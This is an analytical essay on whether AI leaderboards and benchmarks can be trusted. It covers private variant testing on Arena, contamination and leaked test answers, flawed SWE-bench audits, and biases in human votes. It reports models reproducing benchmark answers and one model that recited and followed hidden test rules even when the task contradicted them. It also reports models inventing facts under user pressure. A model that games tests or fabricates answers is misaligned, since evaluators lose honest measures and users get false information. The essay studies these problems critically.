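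Hidden testing matters mainly for the few leads large enough to pass the simple test. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors is no longer statistically supported if its developer tested as few as three variants. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, Yang and Chen find that the first-placed model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would still be supported with 27 hidden variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.849. The highest minimum pairwise correlation they measured in comparable public families was 0.792. On the second version of the leaderboard, one model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained supported after all the corrections they applied.

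The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, and there is no evidence that anyone tested that many variants for the Open LLM Leaderboard. The method also doesn't cover developers who build new variants in response to their scores, which is how people usually develop models.

### What happens when models leave

Arena can also change its scores by choosing which models stay in its battles. Singh and colleagues counted a model as silently retired if it averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025 and was not on the official list of retired models. Official and silent retirements together covered 80% of proprietary models, a modestly smaller share than the 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source ones.

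Part of the cause is that Arena picks new and highly ranked models for battles more often, which LMArena says gives visitors a better experience. Private variants count as new, so each one a developer tests takes battles away from older public models.

To show how retiring a model can affect a ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most prompts came from the first task in the first 1,000 battles and from the second in the next 1,000. Retiring D at the halfway point removed the opponent most likely to beat B. B and C then ranked higher, and A and D lower, than when all four models stayed.

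A reversal from 90% to 20% is extreme, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is on Arena. According to the study, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose a model matched its opponents in English but won 60% of battles in other languages. Other things being equal, this change would have raised its score by about 14 points by January 2025, and it would have missed that gain if it had been retired in April 2023. A developer can gain about as much by luck from testing 50 copies.

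In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, the researchers limited which models could meet. The method ranked all seven correctly when any model could be matched with any other, but put four in the wrong order under the limits. The researchers don't show that Arena's real battles are that sparse. With hundreds of models and millions of votes, it seems unlikely that the models would split into groups with no battles between them.

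Retiring models probably does little to distort the top of the leaderboard, where models are often compared directly with one another. It matters more to someone comparing a new model with an older open one, because part of the gap in their scores may come from a change in the questions.

### Choosing the test conditions

Selective reporting also affects the benchmark tables in launch announcements. Suppose two equally good models are tested on twelve benchmarks, and their scores differ only by luck. Each will come first on about six. Each developer can then publish accurate scores for only the benchmarks its model won.

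Developers can also choose how to run a test. A harness is the software that presents the tasks to a model, passes on its actions and controls what it can still see from earlier steps. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

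The model was the same in both cases, so the difference of 37 percentage points comes from the harness. Both results are accurate, but the lower one is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, and the foundation treats it that way. The higher one may be a better guide to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's tools. A launch table would mislead readers if it set the 99.9% beside a rival's result from the standard harness. Unlike a lucky Arena score, this advantage won't shrink when someone repeats the test with the same harness.

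Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who works on evaluation, describes an earlier dispute about SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. OpenAI reported much higher results for its o1 model than Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the test himself. Reiter says OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless, and he calls this gaming. A failed replication doesn't prove intent, though, because a poorly suited harness may also have lowered the outsider's score.

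For readers who use only launch tables, the choice of test conditions is probably a bigger problem than luck. It can change a result far more, and they may not learn that another result was available.

### What disclosure would settle the dispute

Arena could settle most of the argument about private testing by publishing the score, number of votes and test dates of every private variant. Subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of scores within a family would show how much the variants really differ. With 27 scores, the estimated spread would have a standard error of about 14%, precise enough to tell the two sides' assumptions apart. If the true spread were close to zero, LMArena's 11 points would be nearly the whole effect. If it were around 27 points, the simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 variants would be realistic, and most of that gain would be lasting voter appeal.

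Arena could also publish a separate score based only on votes cast after a model's release. The average drop from the private score to this one, across many launches, would directly measure how much luck inflates private scores. This works only if the private and public entries are the same model with the same settings, so the developer would have to confirm this. For Llama 4, that confirmation would have mattered more than any correction for luck.

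Knowing the number of variants isn't enough. Yang and Chen want leaderboard operators to ask for a record showing that the developer fixed its list of candidates before it saw any results. Without that record, 27 variants could mean that the developer chose among 27 finished models or that it adjusted one model to voters' taste over 27 rounds. Test dates would help distinguish these, but only the developer knows what it changed between rounds.

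For launch tables, a developer would have to list every benchmark it ran, including those where its model did badly, and give the harness and settings for each result. Outsiders could check the settings by repeating the tests, but they couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Arena is in a better position because it has the votes from every private test on its site. It could publish those results under codenames, without saying which company built the models.

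## Whether the field has overfitted to its benchmarks

Private testing and selective reporting affect which results the public sees, but overfitting would remain a problem even if every developer published everything, because a model can get a legitimate score and still do much worse on new questions. Buyers should discount the scores of any company whose models do this. If every company's models do, part of the apparent progress in AI is limited to the tests.

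People use "overfitting" to mean several things. One is adaptation to a reused test set, and another is contamination, where the questions or answers are in the training data. A model can also narrow towards one kind of task because its developer trained it heavily on material that resembles the test. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls this "biased overtraining" and names it, along with contamination, as a main source of overestimated scores. Finally, when a test's scoring is faulty, a model may gain points by giving the answer the scoring program expects instead of a correct one.

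Each problem leaves different evidence:

| Problem | New questions written the same way | A different test of the same skill | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to a reused test | Scores drop | Scores drop | Later, more heavily tuned models lose more than earlier ones |
| Contamination | Scores drop | Scores drop | The model can recite test questions or answers |
| Narrowing | Scores hold | Scores drop | The training data contain many similar tasks |
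| Faulty scoring | Scores hold if the new questions have the same faults | Scores drop | Experts find correct answers marked wrong, or wrong ones marked right |

A drop can also mean that the new test is simply harder, which complicates nearly every study of the subject.

### New questions for old tests

For their 2019 paper *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues made new versions of two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had been tuning against for almost a decade. They collected pictures from the original sources and reused the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they also chose photographs uploaded at about the same time as the old ones. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test had 10,000.

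Let A be a model's accuracy on the old test and A′ its accuracy on the new one. Let D and D′ be the accuracies it would have on an unlimited supply of images collected in the old and the new way. Then

A − A′ = (A − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − A′).

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test, the second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is chance in which new images the researchers drew. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one percentage point.

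Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The old leader fell to third, and the model that had been fourth took its place. On ImageNet the accuracies lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A slope above 1 means better models lost less accuracy on the new test. From AlexNet to the old leader, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. If the later models had improved by adapting to the old test, much of that gain would have disappeared on the new images. The slope was even steeper on CIFAR-10, at 1.69, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because any harder test will spread out models that are crowded near 100%. Recht and colleagues also restored the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only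 the easiest of their candidate images, so most of the drop probably occurred because the new images were harder.

Roelofs, Recht and others then avoided the difficulty problem by using contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for the whole set but see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private score decides the winner. The random split makes the two parts equally difficult, so a systematic gap between the scores suggests adaptation.

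*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 such contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points of zero and favoured the private part about half the time. The five contests with larger gaps all had unusual splits or very small test sets. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest contests, the gap reached about one point. Small discrepancies were more common than chance would explain, especially among the best entries, so there was probably mild adaptation. The paper does not study changes in rank, because luck alone can reorder nearly tied entries.

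These two studies are consistent with the theory that competitors overfit far less to a reused test than they could. But neither covers models that may have been trained on the test itself. The Kaggle study suggests using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptation, while SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard coding benchmark, has 500.

For language models, the closest equivalent is GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as an imitation of GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the selling price per share that gives a total profit of $24. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from a language model, and 1,205 passed checks for correctness,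 style and the size of the answers.

Three checks suggest that the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

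Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Uneven drops are worse for a ranking than the fairly uniform ones on ImageNet, because a model that loses 8 points falls behind any rival that started 5 points below it and loses nothing.

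Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The correlation suggests some memorisation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Even badly overfitted models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tested some little-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many did substantially worse on the new problems, as one would expect if a leaderboard selects partly for overfitting. Anyone who picked a model to build on from the top of that leaderboard was more likely to get an overfitted one.

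### When the answers are in the training data

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested how far cheating could raise benchmark scores. They trained language models with fewer than 250 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a collection of ten benchmarks. One, with 69 million parameters, scored 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The best genuine entry on the leaderboard at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%.

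This small model was trained on nine of the ten test sets and beat the leaders on all nine. On the tenth, a four-option science quiz called OpenBookQA, it scored zero, although random guessing would have given about 25%. It had apparently not even learned to answer in the required form.

Hasan and colleagues describe this as a worst case, and it isn't evidence that any developer has done the same. Anyone who gave such a model one new question would notice. Leaked answers are much harder to detect in an otherwise capable model, because it can also answer many new questions.

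*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the best recent evidence of such leaks. It studied four open base models from Chinese companies, which had not yet had the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced four programming problems in their original order, including a misspelling of "example".

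The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8k. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and Tencent's reproduced 6.7%, and neither reproduced any OpenBookQA question in full.

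The researchers then recalculated the scores across 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Average score | After marking leaked questions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment. However, the adjustment exaggerates how much the leak raised ERNIE's score, since a model may be able to solve a question that it can also recite. ERNIE's adjusted score on GSM8k is 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions were still eligible, so it answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 91% of the full set. On HumanEval, it solved all six problems it had not recited.

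Those remaining questions may not be clean either, because a model can have seen a question without reciting it under this prompt. The leak is hard to dispute, but only testing on new questions, written as carefully as those in GSM1k, would show how many points it added. A research group that chose its base model by average score would have picked ERNIE, and every model it built from ERNIE would have started with the leaked answers.

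### Preparing for Arena

Arena's defenders say the site is hard to overfit because users ask new questions every day. Singh and colleagues tested that claim with the prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. In 197,217 single-question conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December came up again word for word in January, or 9% if very similar wording is counted.

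If about 7.3% of January's prompts were repeats, and a developer's preparation raised its model's win rate on them from 50% to 70%, the model's overall win rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 10 Arena points. LMArena thinks a developer can gain about that much by luck from 50 private tests, so recycled prompts alone can't explain a large lead.

A developer can gain more by learning what Arena's visitors generally ask. Singh and colleagues note that a published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded some documents that a business might want a chatbot to read.

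Some developers have seen far more of these prompts than others. Singh and colleagues estimate from the number of battles that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. By these estimates, OpenAI and Google together received slightly more than all the open models combined. LMArena objected that an earlier version of the study made the open models' share look like 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics put it at 40.9%. The study's two figures for open models now add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains.

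To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' training data, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mixture. GPT-4o then chose between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
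|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points on Arena if human voters had produced these win rates. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a static set of 500 questions judged by a language model, not by people. Singh and colleagues justify using it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation among models that weren't trained on Arena data doesn't guarantee that the two will agree about models that were. This is another instance of Goodhart's law, and it weakens the critics' evidence.

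The flat MMLU scores are also ambiguous. Singh and colleagues take them as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena, but a short course of training on conversations wouldn't normally teach a model more law or chemistry. MMLU would probably have stayed flat even if the model had become better at conversation in general. A more informative test would have people judge the three copies on requests from another source, such as a company's customer service. The gains would be specific to Arena if the copy trained on the most Arena data won only on Arena prompts, whereas a win on the other requests too would mean that Arena data is simply good training material.

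### Coding tests that failed their audits

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to check whether a model's repairs to real software work. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers remove unsuitable problems from an older benchmark, and it became standard in model launch announcements. Eighteen months later, OpenAI told other developers to stop using it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly hidden tests that required unstated details or checked for features the description didn't mention. A program could pass one problem only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions.

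The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult, which are the ones most likely to have faults. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%. The best published result had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which left it 2.7 points below that limit.

The faults also turned out to be useful for catching contamination, because a test that requires an unstated name is much easier to pass if the model has already seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case its written reasoning mentioned the unstated parameter and the software release that had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the leading score had gained in six months.

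OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another fix from only the problem's reference number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the conversations for hints. OpenAI published examples but no rate for each company, so its audit can't show whose score gained most.

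All of this can happen without a developer chasing the score. The software is public, so any company that trains on public code may also collect the fixes. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar point about programming benchmarks in general, arguing that unchanging problems eventually become part of the public material that developers train on.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents then reviewed the flagged problems more closely, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4%). Engineers working separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). Unlike the figure from the earlier audit, these percentages apply to the whole public set.

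The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty problems can't account for all of that. The engineers judged 249 problems broken, but even if models had failed all of them at the start and passed all of them at the end, this would explain only 34.1 of the 57 points. The other 23 or so must have come from the remaining problems, which is still a large improvement. Contamination could explain part of this, although OpenAI had found far fewer signs of it in this benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

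The research organisation Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark, "Flawed" on its page for it. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists three candidates to succeed the SWE-bench family. One, DeepSWE, tests models on adding features to software, with problems that need more code and are harder to diagnose.

By November 2026 researchers were already questioning results on DeepSWE. The MaxxBench benchmark makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE problems. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign of overfitting. But the changes may also have made the problems harder, and the study had no control group like GSM1k's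 human solvers and older models. Kimi scored higher than DeepSeek on both versions.

The same study has stronger evidence from Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out jobs by typing commands. One job asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges, although the instructions didn't contain any. Choral ranges are textbook knowledge, so a musician might guess something close to them. However, according to an automatic judge, K3.1 mentioned hidden rules on 9 of 63 jobs, while its predecessor did so on only one. An earlier audit that the study replicates also found that K3.1 kept following such a rule even after someone edited the task to contradict it, which guesswork would not explain.

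### Progress on tests that are new

A model can't have memorised a test that didn't exist when its training ended. *FrontierMat* (2026), published in October, is a set of research problems in materials science. At least one of five general-purpose models solved 61% of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra came first. *FrontierMat* checked the ranking by randomly resampling the problems 10,000 times, and Astra came first in 97% of the samples. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness is similar evidence, because those puzzles look nothing like a law exam or a list of software faults. It is hard to see how a model could do this well if its high scores on older tests came only from memory.

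New tests can show differences that older ones missed. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older materials-science test, but their scores on *FrontierMat* differed by 18.7 points. That doesn't prove that either had overfitted, because two models with very different abilities can both get nearly everything right on an easy exam.

If the companies' gains were confined to the tasks they practised, progress on one benchmark would be largely unrelated to progress on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models between scores on SWE-bench, a coding test, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Models that scored ten points higher on SWE-bench scored about five points higher on GPQA, on average. This is evidence against extreme overfitting, but not against a milder form, because larger and newer models tend to do better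 on everything and their developers prepare for both tests.

A high score on a new test shows what a model can do now, not how much of its apparent improvement on the old test was real. For that, somebody has to give the new test to older models as well and compare the gains:

share of the gain that is real = gain on the new test / gain on the old test.

From AlexNet to the leading model of 2018, accuracy rose 26.4 points on the original ImageNet test set and 28.2 points on the new one, so 107% of the gain carried over. The MaxxBench comparison can't provide a similar figure for coding because both of its models are recent. If models from 2024 also lost 14 points on the altered problems, the losses would be due to the altered problems being harder, and the gain since then would be entirely real. If the older models lost nothing, about 14 points of the gain would be specific to the original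 problems.

### Whether the laboratories share the same errors

Most of this evidence concerns particular models. To say that the whole field has overfitted is to say that different companies' scores are too high for a common reason. Write the drop in model i's score from an old test to a new one as

drop for model i = d + a + bᵢ,

where d is the extra difficulty of the new test, a is the inflation that all recent models share, and bᵢ is the inflation peculiar to that model or its developer. Sampling luck comes on top.

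Rankings depend only on bᵢ, since the other two terms are the same for everyone. This limits Hardt and others' defence of benchmarks, that the order of models is more stable than their scores. The order would stay the same if every company had inflated its scores by 15 points. Developers could still tell which rival to copy, but everyone would misjudge how fast the field is improving.

GSM1k is one of the few studies that can separate the terms, because results from its human solvers and older models showed that d was about zero. The best models at the time had almost no drop, so a was also close to zero, and the losses in the Phi and Mistral families belong in bᵢ. In school mathematics in 2024, some developers had therefore overfitted, but the field as a whole had not. The leaks in base models also point mainly to differences between companies, since adjusting for leaked questions lowered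 ERNIE's score by 16.6 points and the score of Tencent's model by 1.3.

Related models share some of these errors. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for questions on which a family of related models does unusually well compared with other families. The researchers split the models into two halves that shared no owner and found that a family's advantages in one half tended to recur in the other, with typical correlations between 0.31 and 0.59. They don't identify the cause, which could be training data or something harmless. But the pattern differs between families and is what one would expect if models inherited their peculiarities from a common ancestor.

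The evidence for a shared error is strongest in coding. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, so at least these three companies' models had been exposed to the test, though the exposure may not have raised their scores equally. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points on MaxxBench are similar enough to suggest a common cause, but without older models for comparison, that cause could be d as easily as a.

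For a decisive test, the makers of a new benchmark could write twice as many questions as they needed, divide them at random, publish one half and keep the other secret for two years. Random division would make d zero apart from chance, as on Kaggle. The makers would then test models from every major laboratory on both halves, including some models whose training ended before publication. If all the recent models did better on the published half by a similar margin and the older ones did not, the field would have overfitted to that half. If only one or two companies' models showed the margin, the overfitting would be specific to those companies.

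*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes an easier check for benchmarks that weren't designed to detect leaks. It compares two benchmarks to see whether scores on one rise faster than scores on the other after its release, as they would if its questions were leaking into training data. But developers may also respond to a new benchmark by working on the skill it measures, which would produce the same pattern without any leak.

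Neither method would show whether the field has narrowed. If every laboratory trained its models mainly to repair Python programs, the models would do equally well on the published and locked halves of a test made of Python repairs. (All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from twelve Python projects.) To detect narrowing, testers would have to measure the same job in another form, for instance by tracking how much of the models' work programmers in ordinary companies keep.

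Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a closed model requires sending them to its developer. Zhang and colleagues accepted this risk with GSM1k, but held back a few finished problems so they could check later whether the rest had leaked.

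## What voters reward besides correct answers

Researchers can check whether a model's gains on an exam hold up by writing new questions with known answers. Visitors to Arena ask their own questions, which have no answer key. Their votes show only which of two answers they preferred, and the reason may have been accuracy, layout, length or a cheerful tone.

### How style control works

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) introduced Arena's correction for length and formatting. LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked much lower than many users expected.

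Let βᵢ be the natural logarithm of model i's strength πᵢ. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

Style control adds a term for each of four features:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))).

Each z measures how the two answers in a battle differ on one feature: length, lists, headers or bold text. LMSYS divides the difference between the two values by their sum, so an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gets 0.33, while 520 against 500 gets 0.02. LMSYS then rescales the results so that the features are comparable. Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning.

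Arena estimates the model strengths (β) and style effects (γ) together, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same model writes relatively longer answers in some battles than in others. If the model wins more often in those battles, the extra wins are attributed to length. Arena then ranks the models on β alone, which estimates how they would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

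| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Length matters far more than the other features. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears once the calculation includes length, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

If the rescaled features have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Arena points. The same advantage in lists, headers and bold text adds about 13 points in total. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one in 60% of battles, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, which leaves a lead of 27, or a win rate of 54%.

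When LMSYS applied the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first, so the correction changed the middle of the table much more than the top.

### What the correction gets wrong

The regression shows that longer answers win more often, but not why. LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better. Style control may then attribute the explanation's benefit to length. If half of the length effect in the example above came from useful content, the wordy model's lead should have been about 49 points, not 27.

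The same difficulty affects a rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), in which users compare answers in the company's chat application. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Scale AI therefore corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. With all three corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

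Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. But extended thinking takes time, so if it improved the answers, the correction partly penalized the model for quality. Correcting for formatting is easier to justify, because users had partly been judging a technical quirk in OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without the codes that produce headings and bold type. When Scale AI corrected for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth.

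The original four features leave out tone, so Arena later added a count of emojis and had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. Correcting for tone and emojis lowered Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is still observational, so positive answers may have won more often because better models happened to be more cheerful.

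False confidence is harder to correct for than emojis, because a confident tone is a fault only when the answer is wrong, and the voting data don't record which answers are wrong.

### How often voters choose the better answer

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, the harshest estimate of the votes' accuracy. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI models, doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties.

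The 52% disagreement rate could mean that voters were fairly careful or that their votes were useless, depending on how Surge treated ties. In the Arena log that Chen and colleagues studied, about 36% of votes were ties or "both are bad". If Surge's sample was similar and its reviewers always picked a winner, they necessarily disagreed with all of those votes, but with only about a quarter of the rest. If the sample contained only votes for one answer or the other, voters agreed with the reviewers slightly less often than coin flips would have.

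In 2024, LMSYS compared voters' choices with those of experts, who looked up the facts without knowing which model had written which answer. The battles were between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Voters agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other in 90% of the battles against Llama 2 13B and 79% of those against GPT-3.5 Turbo. LMSYS attributes most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than either opponent, so these choices were probably easier than a choice between two of today's leading models.

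*VisionArena* (2024), a study of Arena's battles over images, compared voters' choices with those of doctoral students. Excluding ties, voters agreed with the students 72% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 56% and 59%. If experts disagree with one another in 41% of battles, Surge's 52% is less worrying. However, the students gave their preferences rather than checking facts, so they may have shared the voters' bias toward answers that look good.

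Some of this disagreement isn't error. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that when two answers are hard to tell apart, even a conscientious voter's choice is partly arbitrary and looks just like a careless one. To find careless voters, it suggests checking whether a user's overall ranking of models resembles other users' rankings, instead of judging individual votes.

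A small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) suggests that people often vote on something other than accuracy. Of 50 conversations, only 12 contained factual claims, and the others mostly involved recommendations, emotional matters or opinions. Nine of the 12 factual answers had at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented title by a real author. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but a voter without special knowledge would miss many mistakes like these.

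Mistakes that voters miss matter more in medicine. On clinical questions, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers were systematically longer and that preference, measured with a Bradley–Terry model, was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. This held for both short and long case descriptions.

People can also pick a winner without having a view on its trustworthiness. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked participants to compare models on several qualities. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of their verdicts on the overall winner, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Many of the models may have been equally trustworthy, but participants evidently based most of their overall choices on something else.

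### A standard that moves

Voters' standards also change. To separate this from changes in the models, Chen and colleagues used only models with published weights and dated versions that the developers had promised not to alter, and compared earlier and later verdicts on the same pairs. Among 14 pairs that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

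Harder questions seem to explain little of the rise, since adjusting for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts lowered the estimate only from 1.71 percentage points a month to 1.57. Companies can also change the hidden instructions they give a supposedly fixed model, which could also have contributed. Such changes are less likely in models whose answers kept roughly the same length, and among those the rise was smaller but still clear, at 1.16 points a month.

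The remaining explanation is the voters: existing ones seem to have become harsher, and harsher people seem to have joined. Among 24,508 voters tracked for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they joined. The log identifies voters by network address, so a family or an office may count as one person. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually with experience. The votes can't show whether people were demanding more or just noticing more faults.

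Across all battles, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had become much better. Arena voters therefore raise their standard of acceptability as models improve. A model that stays the same will look worse as its competitors improve and voters get used to them.

A fall in the share of decisive votes affects scores even if voters' relative preferences stay the same, as they did in 2024. Suppose voters pick a winner in 70% of their votes on a pair of models, and the stronger model gets two-thirds of those votes. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, as in the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, the stronger model leads by about 83 points. If the share of decisive votes then falls to 56%, roughly the decline they found over the first seven and a half months of 2024, and the stronger model still gets two-thirds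 of them, its lead shrinks to 66 points.

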